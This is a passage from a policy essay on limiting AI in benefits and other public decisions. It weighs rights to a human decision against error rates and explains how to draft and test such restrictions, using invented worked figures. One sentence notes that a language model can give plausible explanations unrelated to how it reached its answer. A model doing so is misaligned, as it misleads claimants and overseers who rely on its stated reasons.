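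HMRC resumed its travel checks on a smaller scale in March 2026, opening only 50 enquiries a week and giving claimants at least a month to reply before suspending payments. A separate team checked the handling of every case. At that pace, a fault that went unnoticed for two months would affect about 400 families, few of whom would lose any money in that time. Those 400 cases would also be enough to estimate the share of claimants who were eligible to within about five percentage points. In the second half of April, HMRC raised the limit to 100 a week.

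## Reasons for a human decision apart from accuracy

All these calculations depend on how often a decision-maker is wrong, how much it costs and how long it takes, but not on whether it is a person. A claimant might object if an AI system correctly refused her claim but nobody could tell her why or listen to her side. If the office wronged her despite deciding correctly, a restriction on AI could be justified even when the people who take over make more mistakes.

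Legal scholars discuss such cases as a *right to a human decision*. European data protection law contains a limited form of this right. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, takes the phrase to mean that a person must decide after a machine has classified someone, since people already shape nearly every algorithm before that point. He rejects a general right to a human decision and proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that the European right has "failed on all counts", from accuracy to dignity, and proposes involving people before and after automated decisions and in supervising the systems. Even if both are right, a narrower restriction could be justified where the replacement process gives people something they are owed.

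### Reasons that people can challenge

Huq sets out an argument from explanation before rejecting it. It goes roughly as follows:

1. The state shows people respect by telling them why it is treating them unfavourably and letting them reply.
2. An algorithm produces a score, which gives them nothing to reply to.
3. So a person should make the decision and explain it, even if people make more mistakes.

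Huq answers that officials often give no reasons, as when police stop someone in the street or the US Supreme Court declines to hear a case. He adds that algorithms do rest on reasons, which their designers settled when they chose what to predict and which facts to use. But those reasons are too general for a claimant who wants to correct a mistake. She might learn from them why the model counts recorded addresses, but not which address counted against her.

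Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, notes that agencies have often used automated systems to accuse people of welfare fraud from flawed data, with no chance to appeal. This is a serious harm even if the system treats every group alike. But it doesn't follow that a person has to make the first decision. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, propose an individual right to challenge AI decisions, modelled on the legal protections people already have against the state.

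A human decision-maker may not supply reasons either. *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), an article on the Australian public law blog AUSPUBLAW, discusses Nevada's plan to have generative AI draft rulings on unemployment benefit appeals. The AI would read the hearing transcript and the evidence and recommend a result, and a human referee would review the draft and sign it. Nevada aimed to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes, but the transcript of a half-hour hearing is about 4,500 words long and takes about 18 minutes to read. A referee who agreed with the draft would only have to sign it, while one who disagreed would have to revise it, and the department would investigate the discrepancy. The claimant would receive written reasons signed by a person who might not have had time to check them.

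### The double standard

Critics of the right to a human decision often reply that people are no easier to understand than software. Coglianese and Lai (2022) argue in *Algorithm vs. Algorithm* that government already runs on algorithms "of arguably greater complexity and potential for abuse", meaning human brains and the procedures of legislatures, courts and agencies. They want officials to compare the human and digital versions case by case and choose whichever works better. The philosopher John Zerilli and his colleagues have similarly asked whether people demand more transparency from AI than humans can provide.

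Behavioral Scientist's *Principles for the Application of Human Intelligence* makes the same point through satire, imagining a society used to algorithms and nervous about letting humans decide. It describes an experiment by Michael Gazzaniga on a patient whose brain hemispheres had been surgically separated. The hemisphere that controlled speech saw a chicken claw, and the other saw a snowy scene. The patient's left hand pointed to a picture of a shovel, presumably because of the snow. When asked why, he said you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

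An official's stated reason can be useful to a claimant even if it isn't her real one. Suppose she tells a claimant she is refusing his claim because he lives with a partner, and he proves that they no longer live together. If the office then has to pay, he has benefited from the stated reason. But an official who dislikes the claimant may look for another reason to refuse. A language model can also write a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer.

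The office could test the caseworkers' and the model's reasons by taking 100 refusals from each, correcting the fact behind each stated reason, and submitting the claims again. If the caseworkers changed 90 of their decisions and the model changed 40, challenging the caseworkers' reasons would be much more useful.

*AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (Solove and Matsumi, 2024) argues that comparing human and machine decisions is misleading because switching to an algorithm changes the question. It criticises what it calls the "Awful Human Argument", that machines decide better because human judgment is flawed. A sentencing judge has to consider what punishment is for, while a risk score predicts only whether someone will reoffend. The score can't show how much that prediction should count, and it is unclear what would make a sentence "accurate" unless people agree on its purpose. This objection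 is strong for sentencing but weak when an office is checking whether a claimant's savings exceed a legal limit.

They also defend some inconsistency, arguing that inconsistent bias does less harm than consistent bias. But inconsistency helps only if people refused by one caseworker can try again with another. Otherwise, if half of an office's caseworkers wrongly refuse ten extra migrants each and the other half wrongly refuse none, they do as much harm as if every caseworker wrongly refused five.

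### Someone answerable

A claimant can question an official, complain about her and ask her manager to overrule her. If everyone subject to state power is entitled to have someone answer for its use, and no one answers for an algorithm's decision, then an official should make the decision. Solove and Matsumi accept that there are people behind algorithms, but say that they are often invisible and unaccountable. They borrow a comparison with the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine with a man hidden inside.

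An agency can also name the person who is responsible for a model, and one central decision may even be easier to trace than many small ones. When HMRC wrongly suspended thousands of child benefit payments, auditors could point to the decision to drop a payroll check. They would have found it much harder to explain the same number of mistakes by hundreds of caseworkers acting separately.

That kind of accountability comes after the harm, and a parent whose payments have stopped needs someone who can restart them now. A caseworker can do this only if the parent can reach her and she has the power to change the result. Green objects that human sign-off may leave a junior official to take the blame for a system she couldn't control, and that objection applies here too.

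### Unusual facts

Huq discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman described in Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction*. Taylor lost federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. No one found the mistake until one conscientious official looked into it. The argument from her case is that the state owes a human hearing to people who know relevant facts that the system lacks, because only a person will listen to them.

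Huq finds the case troubling but thinks it obscures the harm appeals can do, because people whom the system rightly refused will appeal too. In the earlier worked example, the AI wrongly denies 400 valid claims and rightly denies 2,400 invalid ones. Suppose 200 people with valid claims and 600 with invalid ones appeal. A reviewer who accepts 80 per cent of the valid appeals and 15 per cent of the invalid ones corrects 160 errors and adds 90. If she accepts 30 per cent of the invalid appeals, she adds 180 errors, more than she corrects. Huq also expects that people with more money or education will appeal more often, so the claimants who most need a correction may not get one.

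He would rather improve the data, which could help everyone with a similar problem. This is a good answer if background checks keep confusing people who share a name. It is weaker for a fact that affects only one person, and it doesn't help Taylor while she waits.

A human hearing can also be pointless if the law leaves nothing to discuss. Under a law that denies benefits to anyone with savings over £16,000, a caseworker can correct the record of a claimant's savings but can't take into account that the money is for a funeral.

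### Judgment based on other people's behaviour

A related complaint is that algorithms judge people by the behaviour of others. Huq illustrates it with a laptop whose screensaver is blue 90% of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue because it usually is. A friend who walks past believes the same because they see it. Both may be right, but only the friend would have believed otherwise if the screen had been another colour.

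Huq thinks this difference may matter when the state blames someone for a past act, though not when it makes a prediction. A benefits office could therefore use a fraud score to choose whom to investigate, but would need evidence of a claimant's own conduct before finding that she had cheated. A caseworker's assumption that people like the claimant usually cheat is no better evidence than the score.

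Narayanan mentions a stronger objection, that jailing people for crimes they are only predicted to commit fails to respect them as responsible agents. If that is right, replacing a risk score with a judge's own prediction doesn't solve the problem.

### Role reversal and mercy

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, offer a reason that doesn't depend on what people or machines do well. They call it *role-reversibility*:

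1. In a democracy, those who judge others should be open to the same kind of judgment themselves, so that judgment is a form of self-rule.
2. A juror could one day be a defendant, but a machine could not.
3. So people should keep making some judgments, even if machines become better at them.

Their main example is the criminal jury. They add, partly in jest, that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants.

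In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies that role-reversibility matters because of what it achieves, and that AI judges might achieve the same things in other ways. For instance, the aim may be to stop judges from imposing burdens that they and their friends will never bear. An AI judge has no friends to favour, and the lawmakers who approve its instructions could be subject to those instructions themselves. This reply won't satisfy someone who values judgment by equals for its own sake.

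Many human decision-makers don't meet the standard of reversible roles either. An immigration judge who is a US citizen will never have to ask the United States for asylum, whereas a benefits caseworker could lose her job and have to claim the same benefit herself. Giving asylum decisions back to such judges doesn't make the roles reversible, though it may be wise for other reasons.

Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) extend the argument to mercy in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*. They say that a humane legal system needs mercy, and that people show it more readily when they could have been in the offender's place. They conclude that mercy can't be automated even in principle.

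Huq points out that nobody is entitled to mercy, so the hope of it is a poor basis for a right. But a prisoner with no right to a pardon could still have a right to have someone consider her request. Mercy can also conflict with equal treatment, which Sunstein counts among the main benefits of algorithms. Suppose 100 claimants miss a deadline because they were in hospital. Caseworkers excuse 60 of them, depending on who opens the file, while a model that applies the deadline strictly excuses none. The other 40 can fairly complain about the caseworkers, but the model's consistency doesn't help them. If the office wrote an exception for hospital stays, the model could excuse all 100, so mercy is most useful in cases that nobody thought to write an exception for.

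Mercy can also be hard to distinguish from favouritism. In Posner and Saran's war-crimes experiment, legally irrelevant sympathy swayed federal judges but not GPT-4o. Solove and Matsumi might see something valuable in the judges' response, while Sunstein might see unequal treatment. Solove and Matsumi wrote that machines couldn't yet make moral judgments, but they were mostly discussing scoring systems, and a language model can now read a claimant's letter and recommend an exception. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez would presumably say that this still isn't mercy, because the model could never be in the claimant's position.

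### What affected people want

The best evidence on benefit claimants comes from *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025), which reports three surveys with 3,249 people. In the first two, participants rated their preference between a public servant and an AI program that was usually faster but wrongly refused more claims, on a scale from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). About half answered for themselves, and the rest as they thought the other group would.

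| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 987 | 1,462 |
| Share claiming benefits | 20% | 48% |
| Wait for a public servant's decision | 8 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Time saved by the AI | 1 to 6 weeks | 0 to 3 weeks |
| Extra wrongful refusals by the AI | 5 to 30% | 0 to 20% |
| Extra refusals accepted per week saved | 2.4 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Claimants' average score compared with non-claimants' | 5.9 points lower | 5.7 points lower |
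| Non-claimants' overestimate of claimants' scores | 6.4 points | 4.2 points |

In the third survey, 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI programs. Claimants gave speed about half as much weight as non-claimants did, but they gave accuracy nearly as much weight. This is surprising because claimants are the ones who wait for the money.

When the AI and the public servant were equally fast and accurate, British participants answering for themselves gave an average score of 45.4, a real but mild preference for a person on a scale where 50 means no preference. Telling participants that claimants could appeal to a public servant made no clear difference to their choices, even though they believed it. *Automatically disadvantaged* (2025), the Max Planck Society's press release about the study, says the option to appeal slightly increased trust.

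The surveys never offered an AI that made fewer mistakes than the public servant, so they can't show how many extra wrongful refusals people would accept to have a human decide, which is what a regulator would need to know. A new survey could offer a public servant who wrongly refuses 10 valid claims in 100 and an AI that wrongly refuses 9, then widen the gap until people switch to the AI.

Claimants should be asked directly how willing they are to use AI. British non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness even when paid for accurate guesses, and those who had claimed other benefits in the past were not noticeably more accurate.

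People may also judge a process by how it looks. In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who let out holiday homes and then surveyed 223 people about a city's search for illegal rentals. Participants thought a person working with AI would be more capable and more benevolent than AI alone. Two earlier studies found no significant difference in how fair people considered the two arrangements. These ratings can't show whether the person would do more than sign off on the AI's output.

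*An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) discusses people's tendency to prefer human decision-makers even though algorithms generally perform better. This preference is a mistake if people want only the most accurate decision, but it makes sense if they also want an explanation. Some may think a person is easier to persuade, a reason Yurrita and colleagues cite from earlier research. Having someone to persuade could appeal to both Catherine and Elizabeth Taylor.

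People's preference for human decisions may also change. In *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review, Coglianese notes that customers who use eBay's automated dispute tool are more likely to return than customers who never have a dispute. But frequent customers are probably more likely to have disputes, and a benefits claimant can't switch to another provider.

### Tradeoffs and rights

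If a human decision is one good among others, a regulator can weigh its value against the harm from extra errors. In the worked example, with both kinds of error counted equally, the caseworkers cause 200 more units of harm a year than the AI, or £200,000 at £1,000 a unit. The restriction is worthwhile if a human decision is worth more than £20 to each of the 10,000 claimants. If it matters only to the 3,200 people whom the caseworkers refuse, it has to be worth more than £62.50 to each of them. If what people value is an explanation, and the caseworkers are so rushed that they explain only a quarter of their refusals, each explanation has to be worth more than £250 to the person who gets it.

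Henderson and Brennan-Marquez would reject this calculation, because they think role-reversibility is a reason to keep human judgment even if machines become better "in every utilitarian sense". Their opponents can point to the 300 extra people whose valid claims the caseworkers deny. But a mistaken decision doesn't always violate someone's rights, and a defender of human decisions could say that these 300 denials don't. Huq makes the same point about Catherine Taylor, noting that criminal courts convict on proof beyond reasonable doubt and so accept that some innocent people will be convicted.

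Public support isn't enough to establish a right. Shany (2023) finds that advocates of new human rights have relied on moral claims, analysis of a problem and broad political support, but how they have argued in the past doesn't show which rights people should have. Huq recounts that in 2018, Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure and stopped using a highly effective model for finding defective water pipes. The people who took over found far fewer. Residents had good reason to want an explanation of where the city was digging, but the city could have provided it and kept the model.

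Whether a claimant may give up her right to a human decision depends on why the right exists. If it exists to give her an explanation or a hearing, she could reasonably choose a faster AI decision instead, and the office could offer both. If it exists because citizens should govern one another, as Brennan-Marquez and Henderson argue, she may not be entitled to give it up on her own.

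## Writing a restriction and testing it afterwards

Laws that give people a right to a human decision rarely set a standard for how well the human must decide. Anyone drafting a restriction on AI therefore has to describe the process that will replace the AI, and arrange to test whether that process does better than the AI did.

### What current laws require

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include tools for deciding who gets public benefits. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, companies must design these systems so that a person can understand the output, override it, stop the system and stay aware of automation bias. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use the systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

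Neither article requires anyone to check whether overseers catch mistakes, or whether people would decide better without the system. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the Act focuses on providers, the companies that supply the systems, and doesn't adequately address design and working conditions as causes of over-reliance. A caseworker who knows about automation bias may still rely too much on the system if they have only six minutes for each file.

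These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Systems in use before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A benefits office that installs a model in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years before Article 14 applies.

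Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. It allows them if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it, so adding a human signature doesn't always avoid the rule. But Article 22 doesn't require a human decision-maker to be more accurate than the software.

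The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) then welcomed an early text from member states that seemed to drop the change. Member states announced a common position on 21 October in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The next day, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks couldn't begin until the European Parliament settled its own position. The existing Article 22 therefore still applied in early December.

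Britain loosened its version with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. The Act generally lets organisations make significant decisions about people without "meaningful human involvement". They must tell people about the decision and let them respond, contest it and ask for a person to intervene. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The Act doesn't require anyone to compare the software with the people it replaces.

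US federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to introduce safeguards, including testing before use, an impact assessment, trained human overseers and a way to appeal. The assessment must describe the AI's expected benefit, such as lower costs or shorter waits. An agency could show the benefit by measuring how well people did the job before, but the memorandum doesn't require this.

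An agency's chief AI officer may waive a safeguard for a particular system after finding in writing that the safeguard would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The first ground is a form of risk tradeoff analysis, but it compares the AI's risks with and without the safeguard rather than comparing the AI with people.

Green found that policymakers who call for human oversight rarely cite evidence that it works. An agency could comply with all of these oversight rules without knowing whether people or the AI decide better. A regulator that wants that comparison has to require it in the restriction itself.

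### Drafting choices

Suppose a regulator writes that a benefits office "must not use AI to select claims for investigation". That rule would stop the office from using the invented screening model from earlier, which makes 900 errors per 10,000 claims, and leave the work to caseworkers, who make 800. A narrower rule might do better if the model does especially badly on claimants with several employers, whose income varies from month to month.

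| | Model's errors | Caseworkers' errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 claims with several employers | 450 | 250 |
| 8,000 other claims | 450 | 550 |
| All claims | 900 | 800 |

If caseworkers take over only the first group's claims, errors fall to 700. The restriction works only if the office can identify those claims before the model scores them. If a fifth of people with several employers have only one on record, the model will still score the claims of that fifth.

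The drafter also has to decide what evidence would be enough to lift the restriction. California's order keeps Waymo's driverless cars off freeways until the company shows it has fixed the problem, but a regulator can also set a numerical test in advance. For example, it might allow the model back once it makes fewer errors than caseworkers on 1,000 randomly chosen claims. This test becomes easier to pass if the caseworkers get worse, so the regulator might add a fixed limit on needless investigations.

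A pass should count only for the version tested. Reed and colleagues note that companies supplying AI may keep known risks confidential, so the organisation using a system may never hear of them. They also cite research on "runtime behavioural drift", in which an AI agent's behaviour changes as it accumulates interactions. The restriction could require the supplier to report updates and known faults, and the office to repeat the test after any major change.

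An expiry date keeps a temporary rule from becoming permanent just because nobody reviewed it. But if the rule lapses automatically after two years, a supplier that dislikes it has a reason to withhold evidence and wait. The regulator could publish its findings three months before the expiry date and extend the rule if the supplier has not handed over data.

Finally, the restriction should specify what the human decision-makers get. A requirement for "adequate training" is hard to enforce, but "at least 20 minutes for each doubtful claim" is easy to check and makes the office work out how many staff it needs. The drafter could also require written criteria for opening an investigation, phone access to the claimant, and a noise audit twice a year.

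### Guidelines and second opinions

Improving human decisions can sometimes prevent more harm than either using the AI or simply banning it. Suppose the office studies past investigations and gives caseworkers a short checklist of the facts that most often revealed a wrong claim. Using the checklist, they pick out 900 claims, 250 of them wrong. A second caseworker reads each of the 900 without seeing the first's notes, and the office investigates only if both are suspicious. The second caseworker is also suspicious of 200 of the 250 wrong claims and 260 of the 650 correct ones.

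| | Correct claims investigated | Wrong claims missed | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 700 | 200 | 900 |
| Caseworkers alone | 450 | 350 | 800 |
| Caseworkers with checklist and second reader | 260 | 300 | 560 |

The new process makes fewer errors of both kinds than unaided caseworkers. It misses 100 more wrong claims than the model but needlessly investigates 440 fewer households, so it does less harm than the model unless a missed claim is more than 4.4 times as bad as a needless investigation. The 900 second readings would take 225 hours if each takes 15 minutes.

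There is some evidence for both parts. US federal judges' sentences varied less from judge to judge after sentencing guidelines were introduced, and averaged expert ratings of counselling sessions were much more reliable than single ones. The AI Act will require a second opinion for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, when its oversight duties start to apply in December 2027. Two competent people will have to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, though lawmakers can exempt police, border and asylum authorities if they consider this disproportionate.

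A second reader who sees only suspicious files may start to assume that every claimant is cheating. The office could mix in some files that the first caseworker passed, which would also reveal some of the wrong claims that the checklist misses. But neither reader will notice a kind of error that the checklist leads both to ignore.

### Recording decisions before the change

A test of the restriction has to begin before it takes effect, and preferably before anyone announces it, because staff may change how they work once they know they will lose the model. For each claim, the office should record the decision, the reasons for it, how long it took and the facts the caseworker had.

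If caseworkers see the model's scores, these records show how they decide with the model. To learn how they decide without it, the office can hide the score on a random sample of claims and repeat the test some months after the change.

### Phasing the restriction in

Comparing one office before and after a restriction can't separate the restriction's effect from everything else that changed at the same time. Suppose an agency with 20 offices removes the model from 10 of them, chosen at random, and measures needless investigations per 1,000 claims.

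| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten offices that lose the model | 70 | 50 | −20 |
| Ten offices that keep it | 68 | 60 | −8 |

Something other than the restriction, perhaps better payroll data, reduced needless investigations everywhere. If it would have reduced them by 8 in the first ten offices too, the restriction accounts for only 12 of the total reduction of 20 there. Choosing those offices by lot makes this assumption more plausible. If managers had instead removed the model from the best-staffed offices first, the restriction might look better than it is.

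Twenty offices provide less evidence than their thousands of claims suggest, because claims in one office share the same managers and habits. The number of independent claims that would be equally informative is roughly

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

where *n* is the number of audited claims, *m* is the number audited in each office, and *r* is the share of the variation in errors that comes from differences between offices. If the agency audits 500 claims in each of 20 offices and *r* is 0.01, its 10,000 audits are worth only about 1,670 independent ones. The margin of error on the difference in error rates would be about 2.7 percentage points, too wide to detect a gap of 9 per cent against 8. Auditing more offices would help more than auditing more claims in each, and so would comparing each office with its own earlier record.

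The agency could instead randomize individual claims, showing caseworkers the model's score for some and not for others. This gives a more precise answer, but caseworkers may apply what they learn from the scores to claims where no score is shown. The same problem could have hidden some of the algorithm's effect on bail decisions in Dane County.

If the law requires every office to stop using the model eventually, the agency can choose the order by lottery. The comparison group, made up of offices still using the model, shrinks as the restriction spreads and disappears before slow effects such as staff turnover have appeared. Keeping the model in a few offices for an extra year would help. Amsterdam had no comparison group from the start of its live pilot, because Smart Check took over all the initial screening.

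### Running the AI silently

The office can also let the restricted model keep scoring claims but hide the scores from everyone until the caseworkers have decided. It can then compare the model's scores with the caseworkers' decisions and check only the claims on which they disagree. When they agree, both are right or both are wrong, so those claims can't affect the difference in how many errors they make.

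Suppose the model would flag 1,000 of 10,000 claims, unaided caseworkers flag 600, and both flag 240 of the same ones.

| | Claims | Wrong claims | Correct claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the model flags | 760 | 210 | 550 |
| Only caseworkers flag | 360 | 60 | 300 |

In the first row, the model makes 550 errors and the caseworkers make 210. In the second, the model makes 60 and the caseworkers make 300, so the caseworkers make 100 fewer errors overall. The office already investigates the 360 claims that caseworkers flag, so it needs extra checks only on the 760 in the first row. If it checked a random 200 of those, it could estimate the caseworkers' advantage at about 100 errors, give or take 80. That estimate would be much more precise than the 20-office trial's, but about 145 people with correct claims would face a check only because of the test. Reading bank records that the office already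 holds would trouble them less than a home visit.

Silent running compares caseworkers' decisions with those the office would make if it always followed the model's advice. It can't show what caseworkers would do if they saw the scores, or whether claimants would behave differently if they knew a model was screening them. The comparison also fails if scores leak to caseworkers, or if the office stops maintaining the data the model needs.

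The restriction may also rule out running the model silently. The AI Act's exemption for testing before a product's release doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, and data protection law still applies, as the marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) shows. If the regulator objected to the model because it collects too much personal data, running it silently would continue the harm.

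The law also makes it easier to test a model for bias than to test people. Under strict conditions, the amended AI Act gives organisations that use AI a legal basis for processing sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias in their systems. That basis doesn't obviously extend to checking caseworkers who no longer use AI. A regulator who wants to compare group disparities should settle whether it does before the test begins.

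### Appeals, delays and unserved people

After a restriction, an office's error rate can fall because it decides fewer claims. Suppose 10,000 people apply and caseworkers decide 8,500 claims within three months, getting 8 per cent of them wrong. They make 680 errors, compared with the model's 900, but 1,500 people are still waiting. The office should follow everyone who applied and report how long they waited and how many withdrew.

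Appeals arrive sooner than most other evidence but are easy to misread. If appeals fall from 5 per 100 refusals to 3, caseworkers may be making better decisions, or claimants may not know how to challenge a refusal. The share of appeals that succeed helps a little in telling these apart, but a random audit is still necessary because people who appeal aren't typical of everyone who is refused.

The mix of claims can also change. People who plan to cheat might choose an office without the model, while honest claimants might avoid one with long delays. Silent running can help detect this. If the model's average score rises from 0.30 to 0.36 in offices that have lost it and stays at 0.30 elsewhere, the offices without it are probably receiving riskier claims. The office should also compare the number of applicants with the number of people likely to be eligible, since people who never apply don't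 appear in its records.

### Withholding a better process

A trial deliberately puts some people through a process that may turn out to be worse. The usual defence is that nobody yet knows which process is worse, and that if the restriction is a mistake, imposing it everywhere at once would expose more people to it. Suppose an AI system decides 10,000 claims a year, and caseworkers would wrongly deny 300 more valid claims than it does. Giving caseworkers half the claims for six months would cause about 75 extra wrongful denials. The office could reduce the harm further by rechecking every denial from the trial and paying what it owes.

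That defence weakens once the results favour one side. The office should decide in advance which results would end the trial early, because repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. Suppose the two processes are equally good, and the office checks ten times as the data build up. If it stops whenever it sees a difference at least as large as chance would produce only 5 per cent of the time, it has about a 19 per cent chance of stopping.

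Some restrictions shouldn't be tested by lottery. If claimants have a right to a human decision whatever the error rates, withholding it from half of them violates that right. The regulator can still test different ways of helping the humans decide, for example by comparing decisions made with and without a second reader.

### A record for the regulator

A regulator could record the whole plan on one page before the restriction starts. This example page covers the narrower limit on the screening model and uses invented figures per 10,000 claims.

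| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Restriction | The model may not select claims for investigation if the claimant has more than one employer. Starts 1 March 2027. |
| Cases covered | About 2,000 claims |
| Replacement process | Caseworkers with a checklist, a second reader and 20 minutes for each doubtful claim |
| Harm it should prevent | Needless investigations fall from 400 to 150 or fewer |
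| Harm it may add | Missed wrong claims rise from 50 to as many as 100 |
| Switching value | Not worthwhile at these figures if a missed claim is more than five times as bad as a needless investigation |
| Reasons apart from accuracy | Claimants can hear the reason for suspicion and answer it before an investigation |
| Evidence before the change | Six months of decisions, with scores hidden on a random sample |
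| Comparison | Ten of 20 offices, chosen by lot, keep the model for a year. It runs silently in the rest. |
| Measures | Both kinds of error, false positive rates by sex and nationality, successful appeals, waiting times, withdrawn claims, and claims undecided after eight weeks |
| Main uncertainties | Whether caseworkers get the promised time, whether employer records are complete, and whether the mix of claims changes |
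| Ends the trial early | Missed wrong claims exceed 150 at the six-month check |
| Lifts the restriction | The current version makes fewer errors than caseworkers on 1,000 random claims from this group, and stays within the limit on needless investigations |
| Person responsible | A named official with the power to change the restriction |
| Review and expiry | Findings published 1 March 2028. Lapses 1 June 2028 unless the regulator renews it. |
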